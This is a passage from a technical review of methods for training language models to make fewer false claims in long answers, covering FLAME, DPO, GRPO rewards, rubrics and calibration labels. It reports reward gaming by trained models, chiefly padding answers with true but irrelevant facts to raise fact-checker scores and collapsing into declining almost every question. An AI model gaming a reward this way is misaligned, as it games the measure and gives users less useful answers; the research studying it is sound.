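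The effect of adding factuality preferences depends on how well the model knows the subject. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the helpfulness-only model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the full FLAME model wrote a shorter one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. When a user asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the SFT model listed only names, while both preference-trained models added details about each actor.

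Other abilities changed little. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, all four models in the tables picked the one true answer between 30.5% and 31.8% of the time. The full FLAME method lowered scores by 0.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### What the ablations show

Lin and colleagues also varied parts of the preference stage to find out which ones mattered. Two of the changes concerned what the fact-checker examines. All the models below, except the one in the first row, were trained on both kinds of pairs.

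| Source of factuality pairs | Win rate | Correct / false claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness pairs only) | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Fact-seeking prompts | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| All prompts | 46.8% | 21.7 / 25.3 |
| Fact-seeking prompts, checking only sentences classified as factual | 51.3% | 25.5 / 36.8 |

Without the prompt classifier, the fact-checker also scored stories, advice and opinions. A story about a pig on the moon contains little that Wikipedia can support, so the version that mentions a real fact or invents the least may score highest on precision. The win rate fell by 5 points. Biographies had 17% fewer false claims but also 8% fewer correct ones. The model seems to have learned to give less information in general. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy might accept that, but the classifier kept this loss of information from spreading to prompts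 where factual precision isn't the goal.

The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. It made mistakes, such as labeling a request to solve a cubic equation as needing facts from Wikipedia.

Classifying individual sentences worked badly. It was meant to stop the fact-checker from scoring phrases such as "Of course", which contain nothing to check, but the classifier also labeled the statement that the Commodore 128 succeeded the Commodore 64 as not a factual claim. When the scorer skips such sentences, errors in them go unpenalized. The resulting model made slightly more false claims than the one trained without any factuality pairs. Penalizing some harmless phrases seems better than missing many real claims.

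The other changes were the two alternative rules for choosing pairs described earlier. One used all pairs that were far enough apart in precision, and the other used a single sum of helpfulness and precision. Their win rates were slightly lower, but the differences are within the margin of error. The sampling seems to have stayed equal. If so, the model saw each pair less often, and the extra pairs these rules produced gave factuality no more weight in training.

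The sum was

helpfulness + 5 × precision,

which puts the two scores on roughly the same scale. In the coffee example, C would score 7.08, D 8.00, E 7.17 and F 6.08, so the pair would prefer D to F. Those two answers differ by 1.67 points in helpfulness but only 0.05 in precision, which makes this almost entirely a helpfulness comparison. Accuracy held up anyway, and Lin and colleagues conclude that a single combined reward could improve both qualities in online reinforcement learning. Their experiment isn't a full test of that idea, because the summed score replaced only the factuality pairs and the model still trained on the separate helpfulness pairs.

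Lin and colleagues did not test the 0.5 filter or the equal mixing ratio separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

### When the preferences disagree about the same answers

Research on other combinations of goals suggests that a filter of this kind is useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, studied pairs on which two goals favor different answers. Let *z* be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is positive when training has raised the first answer relative to the second. If one goal favors the first answer with weight *w* and the other favors the second with weight 1 − *w*, the combined loss on that pair is

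L = −w log σ(z) − (1 − w) log σ(−z).

The slope of the loss is σ(z) − w, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = w. With equal weights, that happens at z = 0, where training started. The pair therefore has zero gradient at first, and if other pairs later move z away from 0, this pair pushes it back.

To measure how much conflicting goals harm training, Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which the goals disagreed on 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs. They used one dataset with ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with ratings for correctness and verbosity (the length and detail of an answer). The conflict between correctness and verbosity is close to the one between precision and helpfulness. As disagreement increased, the models got worse on both goals in both datasets, but the decline was smaller for correctness and verbosity. With one method, training produced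 almost no improvement at 90% disagreement.

FLAME's filter removes most such conflicts. FLAME draws both pairs from the same four answers, and the helpfulness pair always contains the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A factuality pair that exactly reverses the helpfulness pair can therefore survive the filter only if all four answers are within half a point of each other in helpfulness, in which case the helpfulness preference was weak.

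However, the filter probably discarded nearly half of the possible factuality pairs, since the summed score produced 6,340 pairs from the fact-seeking prompts when Lin and colleagues used it without the filter. Li and colleagues argue that conflicts between goals are too common for discarding pairs to be practical. In the dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two goals conflicted on 54% of the pairs. Li and colleagues also found that removing conflicting pairs narrowed the range of trade-offs a developer could reach by changing the weights.

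Their alternative is to have the model sample new answers, criticize and revise them, and keep one only if it scores higher than both originals on every goal. Training then prefers the new answer to each of the old ones, so the goals no longer conflict. In the coffee example, the new answer would have to be as full as C and as accurate as F, which may be impossible when the model doesn't know enough about the subject. Li and colleagues didn't use a fact-checker, so nobody has shown that the method reduces fabrication in long answers.

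A simpler precaution is the length matching mentioned earlier, which doesn't require a helpfulness judge. Chen and colleagues kept a factuality pair only if the preferred answer's length was within 10% of the rejected answer's and its precision was more than 0.1 higher than the rejected answer's. But a preferred answer that meets the length limit can still be vague or badly organized.

### Other ways to set the balance

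Huang and Chen's FactAlign, which mixes factuality labels with a public collection of general preferences, provides a second test of training on both kinds of data. These are their results for Gemma 2B after one round of training:

| Training data | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| General preferences only | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| Factuality labels only | 61.3 | 65.7% |
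| Both | 77.1 | 78.4% |

General preferences alone improved F1@100 but lowered precision by more than 7 points. As in FLAME, the model apparently gave more detail and made more mistakes. Combining general preferences with factuality labels gave the best scores on both measures, and factuality labels alone gave the worst. In FLAME, by contrast, factuality pairs alone removed the most false claims. The repetition mentioned earlier, which occurred without general preferences, may explain the difference.

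After three rounds, Gemma's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to varied questions from 1 to 10, rose from 4.4 to 5.7. Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3 8B, which had already been through preference training, each gained less than 0.1. The general preferences may account for much of Gemma's improvement, since it was the only one of the three without earlier preference training. The factuality training did not make the other two less helpful by this measure.

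A developer can also adjust the balance between accuracy and detail by changing the labels. Huang and Chen varied the share of answers they labeled by precision rather than by recall, which rewards detail. Using only precision labels gave the highest precision, using only recall labels gave the highest recall, and mixtures fell in between.

Some recent methods still combine ratings of different qualities into one score. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), three copies of a language model rate each of four sampled answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and the method ranks the answers by their average rating. Rating conciseness counters the usual preference for long answers. But averaging lets a high rating for one quality offset a low rating for another. An answer rated 9 for helpfulness, 4 for factuality and 5 for conciseness would tie with one rated 6, 7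 and 5.

Other methods postpone the choice until after training. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give one model a separate output layer for each goal. Each layer learns from its own preference pairs, and all the layers share the rest of the network. When the model writes, it combines the layers' scores for each possible next word,

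P(next word) = softmax( Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ ),

where *zᵢ* holds the scores from layer *i*, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to one. The developer can therefore change the balance without retraining. Shen and colleagues report that changing the weights moved the model toward the chosen goal with little effect on the others. Their tests covered mathematics, human values and tutoring, so it remains uncertain how well the method would separate accuracy from detail in a long factual answer.

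*Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the balance between factuality and helpfulness for each question. It fine-tunes a model on synthetic examples that each contain a question, a required level of factuality and a suitable answer. At a given level of accuracy, the trained model gave more information than the methods it was compared with. At the strictest setting, only 23.6% of its answers consisted entirely of verified facts, but the other methods produced no such answers.

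## Scoring fresh answers during training

Lin and colleagues expected that a single reward for both accuracy and helpfulness would work in online reinforcement learning. Online training always addresses the model's current mistakes, unlike DPO, which uses fixed pairs. However, it needs a scorer fast enough to grade answers as the model generates them.

Developers already use online reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This training has mostly rewarded correct solutions in mathematics and programming, and it hasn't improved factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that, on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, factual precision was 10 points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ 32B than for their non-reasoning counterparts.

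### How one training step works

The online methods below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. One step works like this:

1. The current model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The scorer gives each answer a reward *r*.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_N)/N.
4. Training raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.
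5. The updated model writes new answers to the next prompt.

The usual version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Chen and colleagues leave this out. The quantity that training maximizes is

Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β × (divergence from the reference model),

where ρᵢₜ is the probability of word *t* in answer *i* now, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip removes the incentive to push a word's probability further once it has changed by more than ε. The last term is the same kind of penalty as in DPO.

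Suppose the reward is factual precision and the group consists of answers A and B from the earlier scoring example, plus two new answers, G and H.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 0.600 | −0.025 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | +0.250 |
| G | 15 | 24 | 0.625 | 0 |
| H | 4 | 10 | 0.400 | −0.225 |

The step makes B much more probable, H less probable and A very slightly less probable. DPO would use only the order of any two answers, but here the size of the gap also matters, so B's large lead has more effect than G's tiny lead over A. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. As with DPO, training can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never writes.

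Most of the studies start from models that their developers had already fully trained, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3, so they test correction after demonstrations have had their effect. But the researchers don't describe the demonstrations used to train those models, so these results don't show how much of the fabrication came from facts the models hadn't learned. The exceptions are studies that start from DeepSeek's "distilled" models, which are smaller pretrained models fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with more knowledge.

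### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

For an answer with *S* supported claims out of *T*, Chen and colleagues' reward is

R = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW.

*W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The extra 1 in the first term prevents division by zero and penalizes very short answers. A single correct claim earns 0.5 from this term, while 50 correct claims earn 0.98.

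The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no separate reward for detail. Suppose the judge prefers A and G to the starting model's answer, but not B or H. The advantages become +0.04 for A, +0.15 for B, +0.07 for G and −0.26 for H. Training now reinforces the two fuller answers as well as the short one.

Chen and colleagues first ran SFT on 3,000 prompts, with the starting model's own most accurate answer out of ten as the target. They then trained online on about 4,000 other prompts, with four answers each. For comparison, they trained the same SFT model with DPO on pairs chosen by precision and matched for length. These are the averages over the six sets of prompts, with the win rate against the starting model:

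| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on its own best answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online training | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Online training was barely more accurate than DPO, but its answers were more helpful, with a win rate 17 points higher. The DPO pairs ranked answers by precision alone, and when Chen and colleagues trained online with precision as the only reward, the win rate was 43.5%. Going online therefore accounts for about 6 of the 17 points, and the relevance term in the full reward accounts for the other 11. Nearly half of the total gain in precision came from the SFT stage.

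Online training required scores for only about 16,000 answers, compared with about 40,000 for DPO, but it used more graphics processors. DPO training used 16. Online training used 40 to run and train the model, plus another 32 for the fact-checker, which had to run throughout because training couldn't proceed without its scores.

The researchers also varied the weights to see what each part of the reward does:

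| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

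The model in the second row has excellent precision and claim counts, but its answers lost nearly two-thirds of the comparisons with the untrained model's because it had learned to pad them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

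Padding works because general facts are easier to get right than specific ones, and the fact-checker gives both the same credit. The relevance term largely stopped padding, but it returned with λ at 0.1, where doubling the supported claims from 30 to 60 adds about 0.07 to the reward, close to the 0.1 for winning the comparison. With λ at 0.01, the same doubling adds less than 0.01, so some of the difference between the first two rows may be chance.

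Even the main model may pad some of its answers. On Factory, the hardest of the six sets, its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but the judge preferred its answers only 47% of the time. The model was trained on other prompts, so it's unlikely to have learned that many new facts about these subjects. In a low-budget replication, Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, and they used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores, although different models did the checking.

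*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison of DPO and online training because it bases both on FActScore. The starting model, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5 14B, had a FActScore of 48.7% on biographies. DPO raised this to 53.0% and online training raised it to 57.6%. On LongFact, a set of prompts asking for long answers about particular topics, a judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the starting model's 47% of the time, but preferred the online model's only 30% of the time. Online training therefore improved FActScore more than DPO did, but also did more damage to qualities that FActScore doesn't measure. A developer who moves from DPO to online training needs a reward that is better as well as faster to compute.

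### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the graded score with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore. The team collected web pages for each training prompt in advance, so training didn't have to wait for searches.

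The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with this reward, with VeriScore's precision as a reward, and with DPO. The first two columns give the share of false claims in long answers. For PopQA, which consists of short questions, they prompted the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure.

| Qwen3 8B | Biographies | WildHalu | Wrong answers on PopQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
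| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| Online, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 53.9% |

On long answers, the binary reward removed somewhat more false claims than the VeriScore reward and kept the model almost as helpful as before. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to 5.

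This is surprising, because the binary reward gives no credit for content. If every claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. Adding a claim can only lower the expected reward, so the penalty for diverging from the reference model must be what preserves the detail. Removing a claim that is 50% likely to be right doubles the chance of passing. Removing one that is 99% likely to be right raises that chance by only 1%, which may not be enough to offset the penalty.

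A weak penalty removes this protection. In one comparison, a model trained with β at 0.001 learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. But the 8-billion-parameter model in the table used 0.001 without the same damage, so the right value seems to depend on the model and developers have to find it by trial.

The result may also partly reflect when training stopped. Chen, Asai and colleagues ended a run if any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, which helps protect the AlpacaEval score. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score still fell by 23%, so the rule evidently didn't protect it. The VeriScore reward also seems to have lacked a relevance term, and adding one raised the win rate by 11 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The comparison therefore shows that the binary reward beats precision alone,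 but not that it beats a well-designed graded reward.

The researchers tried three compromises between the two rewards: counting a VeriScore above 0.5 as a pass, scoring the share of claims that the documents don't contradict, and asking the checker for a rating from 0 to 10. All three made the model less helpful than the binary reward did. With the second compromise, the model again learned to give true but less relevant facts.

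The reward penalizes only contradictions, so an invented detail that the documents don't mention gets the full score. This doesn't seem to have ruined the training, since the final tests counted unsupported claims as false and their share still fell.

The reward also gives "I don't know" full credit. After training, Qwen3 8B declined 55% of the PopQA questions and 28% of those on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On the PopQA questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 22% to 40%. Across all PopQA questions, wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and correct answers by about 2. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was the same as before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

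Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter all-or-nothing reward for long answers, which requires evidence for every claim. Bad formatting and answers with little information incur small deductions. Unlike Chen, Asai and colleagues, they did not penalize the model for drifting from the reference model. The table's counts of correct and false claims per answer are estimates based on the published averages.

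| Model | Test set | Before (correct / false) | After (correct / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Biographies | 4.8 / 11.8 | 6.1 / 1.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | LongFact | 20.3 / 2.3 | 14.3 / 0.4 |
| MiMo 7B | Biographies | 3.8 / 15.9 | 3.1 / 8.2 |
| MiMo 7B | LongFact | 19.7 / 3.6 | 14.5 / 1.4 |

The all-or-nothing reward worked well on biographies. Qwen3 made about 10 fewer false claims, partly by declining about 30% of the requests, and one more correct claim. On LongFact, where 90% of its claims were already correct, it lost 6 correct claims and only 2 false ones, because the reward makes the model cautious even on subjects where it is usually right.

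Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the lost detail. One gave a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's, but it didn't increase the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model, which produced longer answers and the lowest accuracy on all three sets of long questions. They also tried rewarding the share of supported claims, which gave slightly better claim-level accuracy than the binary reward. The main evidence for binary rewards is therefore Chen, Asai and colleagues' helpfulness results.

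### When declining pays better than answering

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) wanted to reward a reasoning model for recognizing what it doesn't know. According to Amatya and colleagues, who rebuilt the method, the main part of the reward gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. A second part rewards the right format, and a third rewards factually accurate reasoning when the answer is wrong.

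If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

Declining always scores 1, so it scores higher on average than answering whenever *p*, the model's chance of being right, is below 2/3. With a 60% chance of being right, for example, answering would score 0.8 on average.

More generally, if a correct answer earns *c*, a wrong one *w* and declining *d*, attempting pays better only when

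p > (d − w) / (c − w).

This makes it possible to compare the rewards for short answers in several studies:

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declining | Attempting pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | +2 | −1 | +1 | 67% |
| Kang and colleagues | +2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |

Under the third reward, an attempt can score no higher than declining. The model still answers many questions because it started out answering nearly all of them, and the penalty discourages large changes. The threshold in the last row is low, but Wang and colleagues' Qwen3 4B still learned to decline most of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short, obscure questions. Before training, it had answered only 2.7% of them correctly, so declining was usually the better choice. After training, its correct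 answers fell to 1.8% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 71% to 13%.

Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL five times. Four of the runs collapsed, with the model declining 97% to 100% of the questions by the end.

| Run | Learning rate | Declined, first fifth of training | Declined, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With initial SFT | 10⁻⁵ (paper) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Without initial SFT | 10⁻⁵ (paper) | 7.2% | 96.8% |
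| Without initial SFT, with a bug in the factual reward repaired | 10⁻⁵ (paper) | 7.4% | 98.3% |
| Without initial SFT | 10⁻⁴ (released code) | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| With initial SFT | 10⁻⁴ (released code) | 0.9% | 98.4% |

The run that avoided collapse used the paper's settings, which include an initial round of SFT on demonstrations. In a separate test, that round had cut the share of questions the model declined from 23% to 4%. The SFT round probably helps because GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes. If the model declines 0.2% of the time, 98% of groups of eight answers contain no refusal to reward. But the reward still favors declining on hard questions, and a higher learning rate was enough to cause the collapse. The stable run lasted only 150 steps, so it may not show what longer training would do.

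The model that Ren and colleagues released also declines most questions. When Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions, it declined 93% of them, up from 10% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published improvement, but correct answers fell from nine to two, while wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. This reward encourages a model that can answer so few questions correctly to decline nearly all of them, and many users would prefer that to 440 false answers. However, the published accuracy excludes refusals, so it doesn't show how much they increased.

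Models also learn to decline faster than they learn to answer correctly. When Wang and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo model, wrong answers to trivia questions fell steeply in the first 40 steps, while correct answers increased noticeably only afterwards. A developer who stops training early may get a model that has mainly learned to decline.

That caution can depend on the wording of the prompt. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left the instruction out of all the test prompts, the model never recognized an unanswerable question. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt that developers attach to every conversation.

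### Rewarding the content an answer should include

A fact-checker penalizes false claims but can't notice missing ones. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore gave each training prompt a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list, and a third model merged them and marked every point as required or optional. If an answer covers *a* of *A* required points and *b* of *B* optional ones, its coverage is

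C = 0.8 × a/A, until it covers every required point,

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × b/B, after that.

An answer gets no credit for optional points until it has all the required ones, so the model can't make up for a missing essential with extra details. The researchers combined coverage with a support score *G*, which is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and with the same kind of comparison *W* that Chen and colleagues used:

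R = 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 W.

They compared this reward with others on Qwen3 4B. The first three columns are averages over four sets of factual prompts, and the last is a win rate against a fixed model on creative writing, which wasn't part of the training.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
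| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 31% | 42% | 19.9 | 21% |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |
| Rubric only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but answers covered less of what the user needed, and the model became worse at creative writing. The combined reward improved every measure, but it increased support by less than half as much as rewarding support alone.

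The pattern was similar for DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 8B, but the losses were larger. Rewarding support alone cut its factual sentences from 19.4 to 8.6 and its coverage from 36% to 16%. In early runs, its answers shrank so quickly that the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. The combined reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 38% and coverage to 46%.

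The combined reward still penalizes mistakes heavily. A complete answer that wins the comparison but contains one unsupported sentence earns 0.5, the same as a fully supported answer that covers none of the points and loses the comparison. This may explain why adding a rubric doesn't lead the model to add details carelessly again.

These averages need care because two of the four sets give the model a document, and staying faithful to a document is easier than recalling facts. On LongFact, which supplies no document, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3 4B rose only from 17% to 22%, and coverage from 25% to 33%. On biographies written from memory, the share of fully supported answers fell from 10% to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor biographies to the model's limited knowledge of the people, which their training prompts did not improve.

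A rubric can also encourage guessing, as an expert demonstration does, if it asks for facts the model doesn't have. Li, Wang and colleagues avoid this by building the checklist from the pretrained model's own knowledge. They sample eight answers to each question from that model, extract the claims and keep the important ones that Wikipedia supports. One part of the reward is the share of this checklist that an answer states correctly. A second part comes from a small reward model, trained on the pretrained model's true and false claims to assess whether a new claim is likely to be reliable.

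They tested this on the same distilled 14-billion-parameter model they used to compare DPO with online training. They measured recall against a target of 64 supported claims.

| Reward in online training | Biographies, FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
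| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Checklist and reward model | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

The checklist gave much more detail than FActScore alone and was nearly as accurate on biographies. It's also faster during training, because the search for evidence happens beforehand. After 20 hours of preparation, scoring an answer took 2 seconds instead of about 11.

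Li, Wang and colleagues also applied the checklist directly to the pretrained model, without SFT. FActScore on biographies reached 61.2%, compared with 55.7% when they started from the distilled model. They suggest that the distilled model had lost some of its knowledge by imitating the larger model's answers. But on LongFact, training from the pretrained model gave higher recall and lower precision (70.4% against 78.3%), and it gave a lower combined score on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles. The researchers also weighted the parts of the reward separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

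### Teaching a model to mark what it is unsure of

All these rewards judge the finished answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead trains a reasoning model to judge each step of its own reasoning and to leave the doubtful steps out of its answer. The method, calibration-aware generation, uses SFT instead of a reward:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each training question.
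2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims is above a threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps, without adding anything new.
4. The model trains on the reasoning, the reliability labels and the rewritten answer.

When the model later answers a new question, it writes the labels itself, without a fact-checker. Smaller models also go through a second training stage, in which they use their own answers to learn to imitate a larger model trained in the same way.

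The rewriting raised the factual precision of a sample of training answers from 68% to 80%. In effect, it produces demonstrations that leave out the model's unsupported claims, so this solution to the problems of online rewards partly relies on the competing approach, knowledge-matched demonstrations.

The researchers compared the method with the VeriScore reward and the binary reward, both of which they trained themselves. The scores are VeriScore's F1@K, averaged over five sets of prompts. The last column shows the scores without the second stage.

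| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The labels gave the best result for every model. The second stage added 2.9 points for Qwen3 4B and 1.5 for Qwen3 8B. Training the models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong did far worse than any of these methods and cut Llama's score to 24, because a model may withhold a whole answer over one doubtful fact.

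After training, the Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning was only 3% to 13% shorter. To check that the labels control what goes into the answer, the researchers changed some of them by hand. Relabeling unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. The labels seem to work as intended, but their accuracy depends on how well the model recognizes its own errors.

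The two rewards did surprisingly badly on the smaller Qwen models in the new comparison. Training on the binary reward raised Qwen3 8B's score on biographies from 39.9 to 40.1. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a change in the same model's biographies that would raise F1@K from about 0.35 to 0.51 with *K* at 20. The difference in metrics can't explain this gap, so it must come from differences in training or fact-checking between the two studies.

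### What developers have disclosed

Much of this research comes from companies that build language models. Chen and colleagues' team is mostly from Meta, and Li, Wang and colleagues work at Baidu. Several members of Wang and colleagues' team are from Xiaomi, whose MiMo model the team trained. But all three groups describe experiments on openly available models, and none reports using a factuality reward to train a commercial assistant.

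Developers have been more open about the problem than about the remedy. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models as evidence that reasoning models can fabricate more than the models they build on. Meta's release of its training code, data and faster version of VeriScore is the most useful disclosure about the remedy, because it lets other researchers test the reward.

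## Correcting afterwards compared with changing the demonstrations

Preference training, whether on fixed pairs or online, usually starts from a model that has already imitated expert answers, while knowledge-matched demonstrations change which answers the model imitates. Lin and colleagues' FLAME experiments offer the most direct comparison because they tested both methods, separately and together, on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

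### How FLAME changes the demonstrations

Lin and colleagues began with 3,200 Open Assistant instructions, each with a human answer, and replaced about a third of the answers:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the human answers in the usual way and had it classify the instructions, as in the preference stage. It labeled 1,013 as fact-seeking and the other 2,187 as not.
2. For each fact-seeking instruction, they found the five most similar instructions in the collection and put them in the pretrained model's prompt, along with their human answers.
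3. They sampled ten answers from the pretrained model.
4. They went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on its own answers to the fact-seeking instructions and on the human answers to the rest.

In the paper's illustration, a request for a brief history of coffee comes with example answers about the history of Turkey and of Duke basketball. These human-written examples show the pretrained model what a good answer looks like but contain nothing about coffee, so the model has to draw the facts from its memory. The procedure doesn't fact-check the model's sampled answers, so any fabrications in them also become training targets.

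Lin and colleagues also tried replacing all the human answers, including those to requests for stories and advice. That model won 48.1% of comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned model, while the model that kept 2,187 human answers won 51.2%. Human answers probably teach something useful about following instructions, but with 805 test prompts the gap could be due to chance.

### Each remedy alone

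The table gives FActScores. The win rates are against the model that had ordinary SFT followed by helpfulness preferences.

| Llama 2 70B | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1 | – | – | – |
| SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| SFT on human answers, then DPO on factuality pairs only | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
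| SFT on knowledge-matched demonstrations | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |

On biographies, fine-tuning on human answers lowered the score by 8.4 points. Factuality pairs recovered 2.4 of those points (about 29%), and matched demonstrations recovered 4.8 (about 57%). Each remedy removed a little over one correct claim per biography, but matched demonstrations removed 7.3 false claims, compared with 2.9 for factuality pairs.

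Part of the 8.4-point drop comes from longer answers. The pretrained model made about 29 claims per biography and the fine-tuned model about 48, but only 6 of the 19 extra claims were correct. A developer might accept somewhat lower precision in return for more information, but probably not at that error rate. None of the fine-tuned models in the study matched the pretrained model's score of 53.1. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of instruction training to reduce accuracy on tests of knowledge.

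On the other two test sets, the factuality pairs did much better. They removed about 10 false claims per answer on each, while matched demonstrations removed 1.3 on the factual AlpacaEval prompts and 3.4 on FAVA. This may be because the factuality pairs covered a wider range of prompts. They came from a pool of 20,000 new instructions, whereas matching changed the answers to only 1,013. The same kind of classifier also chose the prompts for the factuality pairs and the factual AlpacaEval prompts, so training and test prompts may have been unusually alike. Biographies of obscure people may benefit most from demonstrations that give only as much detail as the model knows. Lin and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations.

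The win rate was also higher with factuality pairs than with matched demonstrations, but the model trained on pairs had gone through an extra stage of training.

### Using both remedies

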